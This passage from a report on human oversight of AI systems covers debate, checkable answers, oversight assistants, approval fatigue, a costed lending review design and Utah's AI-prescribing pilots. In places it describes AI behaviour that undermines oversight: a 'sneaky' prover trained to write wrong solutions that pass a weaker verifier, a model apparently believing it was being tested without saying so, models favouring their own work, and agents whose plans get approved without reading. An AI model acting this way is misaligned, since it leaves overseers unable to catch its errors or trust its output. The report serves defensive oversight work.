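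*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, using weaker AI models as judges. It compared debate with consultancy, in which the system that gave the answer argues for it unopposed. Adding a critic improved the judges' verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. In those three, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The other two pairings showed no benefit.

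The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge checked much less after receiving a critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an organisation can test both conditions on cases with known answers before it pays for a critic. Letting the two sides reply to each other had no measurable benefit, so a single critique may be enough.

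The judges in that experiment were all machines. Elasky and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2024 in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the AI sometimes invented problems.

How much an AI critic misses depends partly on whether the error is in the text or is an omission. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Combining the reviews also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not count. If there were 2,000 false alarms mixed in with the 93 real errors, the combined reviews would hardly help a manager.

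*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that when the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence gave its submissions AI reviews, survey respondents preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Their preference doesn't establish that the AI reviews were more accurate, because a review can seem accurate and still miss the worst error in the paper.

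People also have to notice when the AI reviewer is wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Those rates work out to a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.1, which means the experts could tell wrong assessments from correct ones to some extent.

### Debate: contesting the answer before a judge

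In debate, two equally capable models take opposite sides of a question and argue in turns, and a less informed judge picks a winner. As in a contested hearing, each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge doesn't have to know the subject, but she has to recognise which objections the other side failed to answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues tried this with 507 people across several experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The questions covered ten subjects in science and technology that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of the same AI model, and then chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about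 the subject.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Other people instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Part of the gain may be luck, because the debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so even people who changed their answers at random would have raised its score. Judging by the percentages, that group had about 90 people and the other about 80, too few to rule out chance as the reason their final scores differed. Better support comes from another group, whose accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after they read debates but before they discussed them, though this gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

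Discussion itself did not improve accuracy. The best results came from combining people's separate judgements after a debate and giving more weight to those who were more confident, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confidence also helped in deciding which cases to refer to someone else. Counting only judgements that people rated at least 85 out of 100 for confidence raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but excluded nearly three-quarters of the judgements. If someone else is available to review the remaining cases, an organisation could act on the confident judgements and refer the rest.

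AI judges benefited less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while that of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debate could therefore make judgments less accurate at a bank that replaced its human judges with a small, cheap model.

Developers can also use debate in training. Kenton and colleagues had one model both solve mathematics problems and criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the rest. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers used an answer key to reward correct answers. More importantly, accuracy held up as training continued, because the judge stayed reliable for longer. Without the critic, accuracy eventually fell, and a developer with no answer key wouldn't know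 when to stop training before it did.

This worked only with a word limit. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also left less room for a complicated objection.

A more cooperative version asks the AIs to find the exact point on which they disagree. If one AI thinks the bank's software miscalculates interest in leap years, the manager can run the software for 29 February. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that this method improved judges' accuracy by an average of 12.9%. The method should suit people who can carry out a simple test but can't follow a long argument.

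### Answers that a weaker checker can verify

The third method aims to make the answer easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a small model, the verifier, to predict which solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. They then trained a much larger model, the prover, in two roles. They rewarded the helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and the sneaky role for wrong solutions that it rated highly. They retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the cycle. The verifier became less likely to accept wrong solutions, and the helpful prover had to write solutions that the verifier could check.

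To test whether people benefited too, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was trained only to be correct, its solutions became so hard to follow that the contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly. The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to judge as the prover became more accurate. This is encouraging because only the small verifier took part in the training. In a pilot study with some design flaws, however, people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors.

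The gap between prover and verifier also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It failed when the two were equal, and also at a ten-thousandth, perhaps because such a weak verifier could not follow any solution. Making answers checkable may therefore stop working if the system becomes too much more capable than its overseer.

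Making answers checkable lowered their accuracy, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that about 60% of answers were correct in the earlier experiment, instead of 80%. Kim and Lee avoided this loss by having one model solve the problem and training another to rewrite the solution in checkable form without changing the answer. The solver scored 57.0% and the rewritten solutions 56.9%. But Kim and Lee used small models and didn't test the solutions on people, so it is unclear whether people would find the rewritten versions easier to check.

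Like a good disclosure, a checkable answer must give the reader something to test, such as the line that told the applicant his recorded income was 210. It need not describe how the system reached its result, which many explanation displays try to do. For the bank's software, the system could supply worked examples for the manager to recalculate by hand, but these would expose errors only in the cases they cover.

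All this evidence comes from tasks with known answers, but organisations most need help with tasks where nobody knows the answer. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank debate against methods that check each step of a system's work, at least for AI agents in everyday use. Checking steps works well in mathematics, where each step is right or wrong, but open-ended work often has no such steps.

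### Persuasion and shared mistakes

All three methods let an AI address the person who is supposed to judge it, and AI is already very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

This is a strong reason not to let the system that wrote the software be the only one to explain it to the manager. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that human advisers who misled judges in earlier experiments often did so by obscuring the relevant evidence. Debate is less vulnerable to this because an equally persuasive opponent can point out what the first speaker left out, but it still depends on truth being easier to defend than falsehood.

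Carro and colleagues found that discussion improved the accuracy of panels of AI judges when the panels mixed different models, but not when all the judges were copies of one model. They gave some judges on each seven-member panel true beliefs and others false ones, then let them discuss each debate. On the single-model panels, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a wrong minority switched to the right one 8.6% of the time. On the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%.

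Using different models helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reported that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. Litvak's results are more hopeful, since the systems together caught 22 errors that the best single system had missed. Both findings fit the formula for two readers, which shows that a second reader helps less, but still helps, when the two readers' misses are partly correlated.

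Debate experiments can hide this problem. Carro and colleagues told one debater to defend the true statement, so someone always argued for it. In practice, if both copies of a model make the same mistake about interest rules, neither will point it out. The bank should choose a critic from a different developer and plant errors in the software to see whether the critic finds any that the first system misses.

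An AI judge may also favour AI work. The research group Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. If a human programmer corrects the software, the bank shouldn't ask the system that wrote the original which version is better, because test results would be a fairer guide.

### Assistants that report on behaviour

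Sometimes the overseer wants to know what a system has been doing across thousands of tasks. Suppose the bank's chatbot answers 50,000 customers a week and the manager worries that it promises refunds the bank doesn't give. An oversight assistant, an AI tool that searches and summarises another system's behaviour, can read every conversation and return the 30 that look most suspicious. She can read those in half an hour, whereas finding them herself would take months. She should insist on seeing the conversations as well as any summary, and add a few made-up conversations containing false promises to the records to see how many the assistant misses.

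Other tools examine a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent information while the model runs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model is trained to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from that description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. The AI company Anthropic used the method to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

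A description can help the second model rebuild the numbers and still mislead a human reader, because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods, which a manager with only the text could not do.

Anthropic wants tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, partly because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards safety work that could produce results within about 18 months. Some of the company's monitoring now relies on these tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*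 (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change in research priorities at Google DeepMind. Organisations that buy AI systems should use these tools as an extra source of warnings and keep their other checks.

### Approving an agent's actions

Millions of people without any research tools now oversee AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, such as editing files or making payments. Many agents stop and ask the user to approve an action. After dozens of harmless requests, users tend to approve without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue.

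*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking the user for approval more often can make an agent less safe. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, five of them harmful. If it asks about all 1,000, the user gets tired and catches only 30% of the harmful ones, or 1.5 on average. If it asks only about the 50 that look riskiest, which include four of the five harmful ones, she reads carefully and catches 80% of those four, or 3.2 on average. The fifth harmful action goes ahead without her seeing it, so the agent also needs firm limits on what it can do without asking.

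Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users' fatigue can also affect future systems. If developers treat quick approvals as a sign of success, they may train agents to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that people approve without thinking. Wen and colleagues measured the same problem with hurried raters instead of tired users. Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, which the table applies to the example of a bank clerk whose agent updates customer records.

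| Remedy | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | The clerk writes down what should change before she sees the agent's proposal | Users may dislike it |
| Choosing what needs approval | The agent corrects postcodes alone, groups related changes into one review, and always asks before closing an account | Someone has to decide in advance what is risky |
| Monitoring the overseer | Software notices that she approves complex changes as fast as simple ones | It is workplace surveillance, and staff may work to the measure |
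| Training and practice | She regularly updates records without the agent | It takes time, and may not preserve her skill |
| Breaks and rotation | She changes tasks before her attention fades | The bank needs enough trained staff |
| Better-designed roles | Her pay doesn't depend on how many updates she approves | Careful review slows the work down |

Mitchell and colleagues drew most of these remedies from research on other kinds of automation and did not test them on agents, so a bank should try them with part of its staff first. Choosing what needs approval looks like the most promising place to start, because it reduces the number of requests instead of requiring people to pay more attention to all of them.

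One objection is that people will simply learn to work with agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Anthropic usage data that partly support this. Experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned to watch for trouble instead of approving every step. But the data don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments, and a user can step in only if she notices a problem before the agent has finished.

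Someone who uses an agent at home to book travel has no employer to arrange breaks or plant errors, so the developer has to provide most of the safeguards. For example, the developer can make the agent ask before taking an action that can't be undone, and let the user correct the details instead of only accepting or refusing. Before buying a non-refundable ticket, the agent could show the date, the price and the name on the booking, which the traveller can check without knowing how the agent found the flight.

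## Combining the measures and testing them: a worked design

A traveller checking one flight booking needs only the right details on the screen, but an organisation that makes thousands of decisions has to divide limited staff time among several measures. The best division depends on figures that few organisations have collected.

Take a lender that makes 100,000 automated decisions a year, of which 40,000 are refusals. A decision is wrong if the lender's own rules, applied to the true facts, would have given the opposite answer. By that definition 2,000 decisions (2%) are wrong: 1,200 refusals and 800 approvals. The lender can pay for 5,000 hours of review a year, the work of about three people. It considers four ways to use them:

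- Current staff read every file, at three minutes each.
- The same staff read the files after a 20-hour course, with a four-hour refresher after each of four updates a year. The training takes about 110 hours, which leaves time for 97,800 files.
- Refused applicants get a notice that lists the facts on record and explains how to dispute them. Staff spend 15 minutes on each dispute and review nothing else.
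- A second model from another developer judges every application. When it disagrees with the first, a member of staff acts as arbiter, spending ten minutes on the file before making the final decision.

| Arrangement | Errors corrected | False overrides | Wrong decisions left | Hours used | Hours per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| Current staff | 1,200 | 4,900 | 5,700 | 5,000 | 4.2 |
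| Trained staff | 1,370 | 4,790 | 5,420 | 5,000 | 3.7 |
| Notices and disputes | 170 | 60 | 1,890 | 345 | 2.0 |
| Second model and arbiter | 800 | 390 | 1,590 | 820 | 1.0 |

When staff read every file, they correct the most errors but still end up with the most wrong decisions, because they spoil more right decisions than they correct wrong ones. The second model does better because it sends people only 4,920 files, about one in five of which has a wrong decision. Notices correct few errors but also spoil few right decisions.

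These hours don't include the price of the second model. If it costs as much as 1,000 hours of staff time, each correction costs the equivalent of 2.3 hours, which is still cheaper than reading everything.

### Which assumptions decide the ranking

Every number used to produce those results is an assumption. The next table compares each one with the nearest figures from earlier evidence and gives a value at which the ranking by the number of wrong decisions that remain would change, if nothing else changed.

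| Assumption | Value | Nearest reported figures | What would change the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that are wrong | 2% | About 10% of Meta's removals | Above 14%, trained staff beat the second model |
| Errors that are refusals | 60% | None; a guess | Below 21%, notices do more harm than good |
| Errors current staff detect | 60% | 44% (*EduPanel*) to 70% (Evans and colleagues) | Above 74%, current staff beat trained staff, but not the other options |
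| Errors trained staff detect | 70% | Large gains on practised failures, none on others (Bahner and colleagues) | Below 56%, trained staff fall behind current staff |
| Right decisions staff override | 5% | 10% (*EduPanel*) | At 1%, trained staff draw level with the second model |
| Minutes to read a file | 3 | 5 to 7.5 (Chohlas-Wood) | Nothing, but at 7.5 minutes staff could read only 40,000 files |
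| Wrongly refused applicants who dispute, of the 90% who get the notice | 20% | 3 to 21 complaints per 100 removed posts, by type of post (Meta) | Above 54%, notices beat the second model |
| Rightly refused applicants who dispute | 3% | As above | Above 9%, notices do more harm than good; each extra point also costs 97 hours |
| Valid disputes upheld | 80% | Some change for about four in five people (Federal Trade Commission) | Below 27%, notices do more harm than good |
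| Invalid disputes upheld | 5% | None; a guess | Above 15%, notices do more harm than good |
| Errors the second model flags | 50% | 30% to 71% (Litvak) | Below 32%, notices beat it |
| Right decisions the second model flags | 4% | Alerts on under 1% of scans (Eisemann and colleagues) | Above 7%, notices beat it |
| Flagged errors the arbiter corrects | 80% | 28% for interval cancers (Warren and colleagues) | Below 51%, notices beat the second model |
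| Flagged right decisions the arbiter overrides | 10% | 26% (Warren and colleagues) | Above 17%, notices beat the second model |

None of these figures comes from lending. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also warns that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. The figures are useful for deciding what to measure first, but they are a poor substitute for measurements taken in lending itself.

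The arbiter should come first on that list. Both figures from British breast screening are bad enough to rank the second model below notices. The lender can hope for better results because its arbiter can ask for a pay slip or call an employer, whereas the British arbiters had only mammograms. But if the arbiter only rereads the same file, the lender has little reason to expect 80% and 10%.

The ranking also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Compared with the second model, trained staff correct about 570 more errors and make 4,400 more false overrides. Reading everything would be the better choice only if the average system error did nearly eight times as much harm as the average false override.

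Two systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For a lender handling 100,000 files a year at three minutes per review, such a gap would add 480 hours of work. A lender choosing between suppliers should ask how much review each system needs, as well as how often it is right.

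### Combining the measures

The lender can use the second model and the notices together. The second model and arbiter correct 800 errors, including 480 wrongful refusals, so 720 wrongful refusals remain. If the applicants who were wrongly refused dispute at the assumed rate, they get another 104 corrected. Their disputes can expose mistakes that both models made.

The lender can then search other files for the fault behind each confirmed error. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 errors come from shared faults, such as a scanner that drops a zero from one employer's pay slips. The second model and the disputes will already have corrected about 180 of those. If the search finds 80% of the remaining 220, the lender corrects another 176, more than the disputes corrected directly.

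Altogether the lender corrects 1,080 errors and makes 450 false overrides, leaving 1,370 wrong decisions. This reduces wrong decisions by just under a third, so it would be misleading to say that people catch the system's errors. The work takes about 1,465 hours, including 300 for the searches.

The remaining hours should go first to better arbitration, training and tests. Giving the arbiter 20 minutes per file instead of 10 takes another 820 hours, training takes 110, and the tests described below take about 900. That leaves roughly 1,700 hours for a surge in disputes, or for deciding some applications by hand if part of the system has to stop.

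### Planting known errors

Airports already test their baggage screeners this way. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts stored images of bombs, guns and knives into X-rays of passengers' bags. Many countries require it, and the results help identify screeners who miss too many threats. But some images look unrealistic because of visual artefacts or implausible scenarios, so a screener might learn to spot the inserted images without getting better at spotting real threats.

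The lender can reduce that problem by planting real errors. It takes files that a dispute or audit has proved wrong, changes the names and restores the original mistake. To check that the planted files look genuine, it can mix 50 of them with 50 unaltered files that contain errors and ask reviewers which are which. If the reviewers get many more than half right, the planted files need more work.

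Someone outside the review team should keep the list of planted files and remove each one before a letter goes out or money moves. The planted files should enter the process before the second model sees them. If they go straight to the arbiter, the test skips the step where half of the errors get missed. The lender also needs to plant files it has verified as correct, to measure false overrides. It should tell reviewers that it plants files, and give them the correct answer after each one.

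A measured detection rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way with 100 planted errors, and about five with 400. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% after a course, the lender needs about 360 planted errors each for trained and untrained reviewers.

Small changes in false overrides are much harder to measure. Detecting a fall from 5% to 4% takes about 6,700 verified files in each group, and detecting a rise from 5% to 5.2% takes about 190,000. Yet when staff read every file, one extra percentage point of false overrides adds 980 mistakes, as many as a 49-point rise in the detection rate would remove. A lender that relies on full review may therefore be unable to tell whether a course has helped overall, which is another reason to send people fewer files.

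The tests should continue after the launch, because reviewers who do well in their first month may do badly in their twelfth. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people relied more over time on AI that gave direct answers, and that this reliance later made them worse at detecting even obvious errors.

### Checking decisions nobody disputed

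Planted errors measure how well reviewers catch errors, but not how many real errors remain. To estimate that number, the lender can have an experienced officer decide a random sample of undisputed cases again, without seeing the score, the outcome or any earlier notes.

Suppose 1,500 such decisions include 30 wrong ones, and the officer detects 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of right decisions. She will disagree with 18 of the wrong decisions and about 74 of the right ones. If the lender counted every disagreement as an error, it would report an error rate of 6% instead of 2%. Someone has to settle the 92 disagreements by checking documents and making calls.

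That work confirms 18 errors. To account for errors the officer misses, the lender divides by the officer's detection rate, which it can measure by planting errors in the audit too, and gets an estimate of 30. With only 18 confirmed errors, the true error rate could be roughly 1% to 3%. At 20 minutes a file and an hour for each disagreement, the audit takes about 590 hours. To detect a difference between an error rate of 2% in one group and 4% in another, the lender would need at least 1,100 files from each group, and more if the officer misses many errors.

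The officer can't see facts that are missing from the file, so the lender could also call 300 of the refused applicants and read out the facts it recorded. If none of them reports a mistake, the share of refused applicants with a wrong fact on file is probably below 1%. For approvals, the lender needs outside records instead, because few borrowers will correct an error that got them a loan.

### Withholding the output and following a correction

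The lender can test whether the models' answers help the arbiter by hiding them in a random half of the cases, as Dane County's courts did with their risk score. The lender then compares how many planted errors she corrects, and how many decisions verified as right she overrides, with and without the answers.

If the lender plants 800 errors a year and the second model flags half, about 200 will reach her in each condition. That is enough to detect a fall from 80% to 68% in the share she catches, but detecting a fall to 75% would take about 1,100 in each condition, or more than five years of planting. The lender can therefore find out if showing the answers does serious damage, but it can't rule out less serious damage.

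Another test checks whether a successful appeal leads staff to correct other cases with the same error. The lender creates 20 fictitious applications with the same scanning fault and disputes one of them. If staff correct only that application, the lender isn't using appeals to find and fix wider faults. It should repeat the check after the next software update to see whether corrected errors have returned, since Equifax had no system to stop deleted errors from reappearing.

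### Indicators that mislead

Many organisations report that a person reviews each decision. A draft law that Utah published on 24 November 2026 lists five practices that would not count as meaningful review of medical AI, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The first three are reviewing only a sample of outputs, reviewing outputs after patients have received them, and checking only that the software worked or that every field is complete. The other two are letting an output take effect unless a clinician steps in, and relying on a clinician who is overloaded, rushed or poorly informed about the case.

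The list is a good test of whether anyone protects the individual patient, though sampling and later checks still help measure how well the system works. The loan officer who has three minutes per file might fail the last part of the list.

Course completion measures attendance. The AI-trained physicians who followed ChatGPT's planted errors had all completed 20 hours.

A low override rate can mean that the system is good or that nobody is checking. But if 2% of decisions are wrong and staff override only 0.5%, they can't have caught more than a quarter of the errors. An override rate that matches the error rate is only weak evidence that staff are catching the errors. Staff who override a random 2% of files will have the same override rate as a perfect reviewer but catch only about 2% of the errors, or 40 out of 2,000.

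Staff may also follow the system to avoid blame. In a Brown University study that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and was sued. Without AI in the story, 56.3% sided with the patient. The share rose to 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, but fell to 48.8% when readers also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. An organisation that wants people to override bad advice should keep a record of how often the advice is wrong.

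Few appeals may mean that there are few errors, that people don't know about the decision, or that they expect to lose. Google Shopping users hardly ever appealed, but most of their appeals succeeded.

Reviewers' speed and confidence are no better as measures of how well they catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't change meaningfully. Asking reviewers whether they checked properly won't help much either. *Looks Fine to Me* reports a preliminary study of 12 users, who accepted plausible output without evaluating it thoroughly and recognised this only in retrospect.

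### What Utah's samples could detect

Utah's pilot of AI prescribing shows how an organisation can loosen review in stages. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review) that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks weekly samples.

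The ABC News report *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Leib, 2026), which draws on the company's announcement, gives a different schedule for the last stage. In this version, a physician will review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. Two physicians independently approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

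A hundred patients can reveal only common problems. If the AI's true agreement rate were 92%, it would have an 18% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. If one patient in 1,000 suffered serious harm, the first 100 patients would probably include no such case, and the first 500 would include one only 39% of the time. Even if none of 500 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about six in 1,000.

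The later samples are no more sensitive. Suppose 1,000 patients a month use the app, so a physician reviews 100, and she normally disagrees with 4% of prescriptions. An alarm set at eight disagreements would go off by mistake about once in 20 months. If the disagreement rate doubled to 8%, the alarm would have only a 55% chance of going off each month. Weekly samples of 25 would reveal a sudden collapse sooner, but they would not detect a small decline any better unless someone added them up.

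Whether the company meets the 95% threshold also depends on how it counts agreement. In another Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI assesses requests to renew prescriptions. Physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. An account quoted by Human Progress gives 97%, because it counts every case in which at least one of two physicians agreed. These results would meet Nolla's threshold only under the second count.

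Agreement can also hide errors that the physician and the AI share. If a patient leaves an allergy out of the questionnaire, neither will know about it. The physicians may not be fully independent either. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) notes that one physician overseeing the pilot is also the company's chief medical adviser. The state could have outside physicians judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer. The state's contract with the company, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), already allows the company to share anonymised patient data with outside auditors.

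Utah requires more evidence where mistakes could do more harm. The company Legion runs an AI that renews prescriptions and must refer patients with signs of suicidality or mania to a clinician. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the AI's first 250 requests in advance, with a required agreement rate above 98%, and the next 1,000 afterwards, with a required rate above 99%. An AI with a true agreement rate of 98.5% would have only about a 7% chance of passing the second review.

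Nolla's best protection against rare harm is probably the limit on what its AI can do. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and only for adults without severe acne. Those limits apply to every patient, including the 90% whose prescriptions aren't in the sample physicians review.

### A checklist for an existing arrangement

1. List the errors the system can make and write beside each one who has the evidence to notice it in time. A supervisor who sees only the score doesn't count.
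2. Name the person who must act on each error. When Gaube and colleagues documented the roles around a hiring system, they found two official overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility. Record which version of the system is running and who hears about it when it fails, as Utah's draft law would require of hospitals.
3. Divide the overseers' hours by their number of cases. If the answer is less time than a careful check takes, the arrangement can't work as described.
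4. Ask for the detection rate and the false override rate from recent planted cases, separately for each serious kind of error.
5. Ask for the estimated error rate among decisions nobody disputed, with its margin. If nobody has measured it, treat it as unknown, however few complaints there are.
6. Subtract the mistakes that overseers introduce from the errors they correct, and state how much worse one kind is than the other.
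7. File a test dispute. Record how long it takes, whether anyone opens the evidence and whether the decision changes.
8. Pick a confirmed error from last year and ask how many similar cases the organisation found and corrected.
9. Find out who appoints and pays the reviewers, and whether an outsider can repeat their work.
10. Ask for the written result that would stop the system, who has the authority to stop it, and how staff would make the decisions the next day.

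The last item matters because a general power to stop is easy to leave unused. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending Doctronic's pilot (Tanner, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, 2026). The state let it continue, and in November a practitioner was still authorising every request. Officials said they could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks (Utah Department of Commerce, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). A number fixed in advance makes it harder to argue afterwards that a bad result is good enough.

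The first item may list some errors that no one is named to catch. If the organisation can easily undo the harm, it can keep the system running and audit the results. If the harm is serious and hard to undo, it should restrict the system to cases where someone can catch the error. For the lender, these might be errors about applicants with seasonal income. No document shows whether they will repay, both models learned from the same few examples, and refused applicants never get the chance to prove the models wrong.

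The lender could stop automatic refusals for this group and have officers decide. Its reserve of 1,700 hours would cover 5,100 applications at 20 minutes each. This helps only if the officers judge such applicants better than the system does. If they don't, the lender could offer small loans to a random selection of those it would have refused, and learn from who repays.

Restriction won't work if the lender can't tell which applicants are affected or has too few staff to take over their cases. The lender should then stop using the system for any decision where a mistake could cause someone to lose a home, and return to simpler lending rules that its staff and applicants can check.
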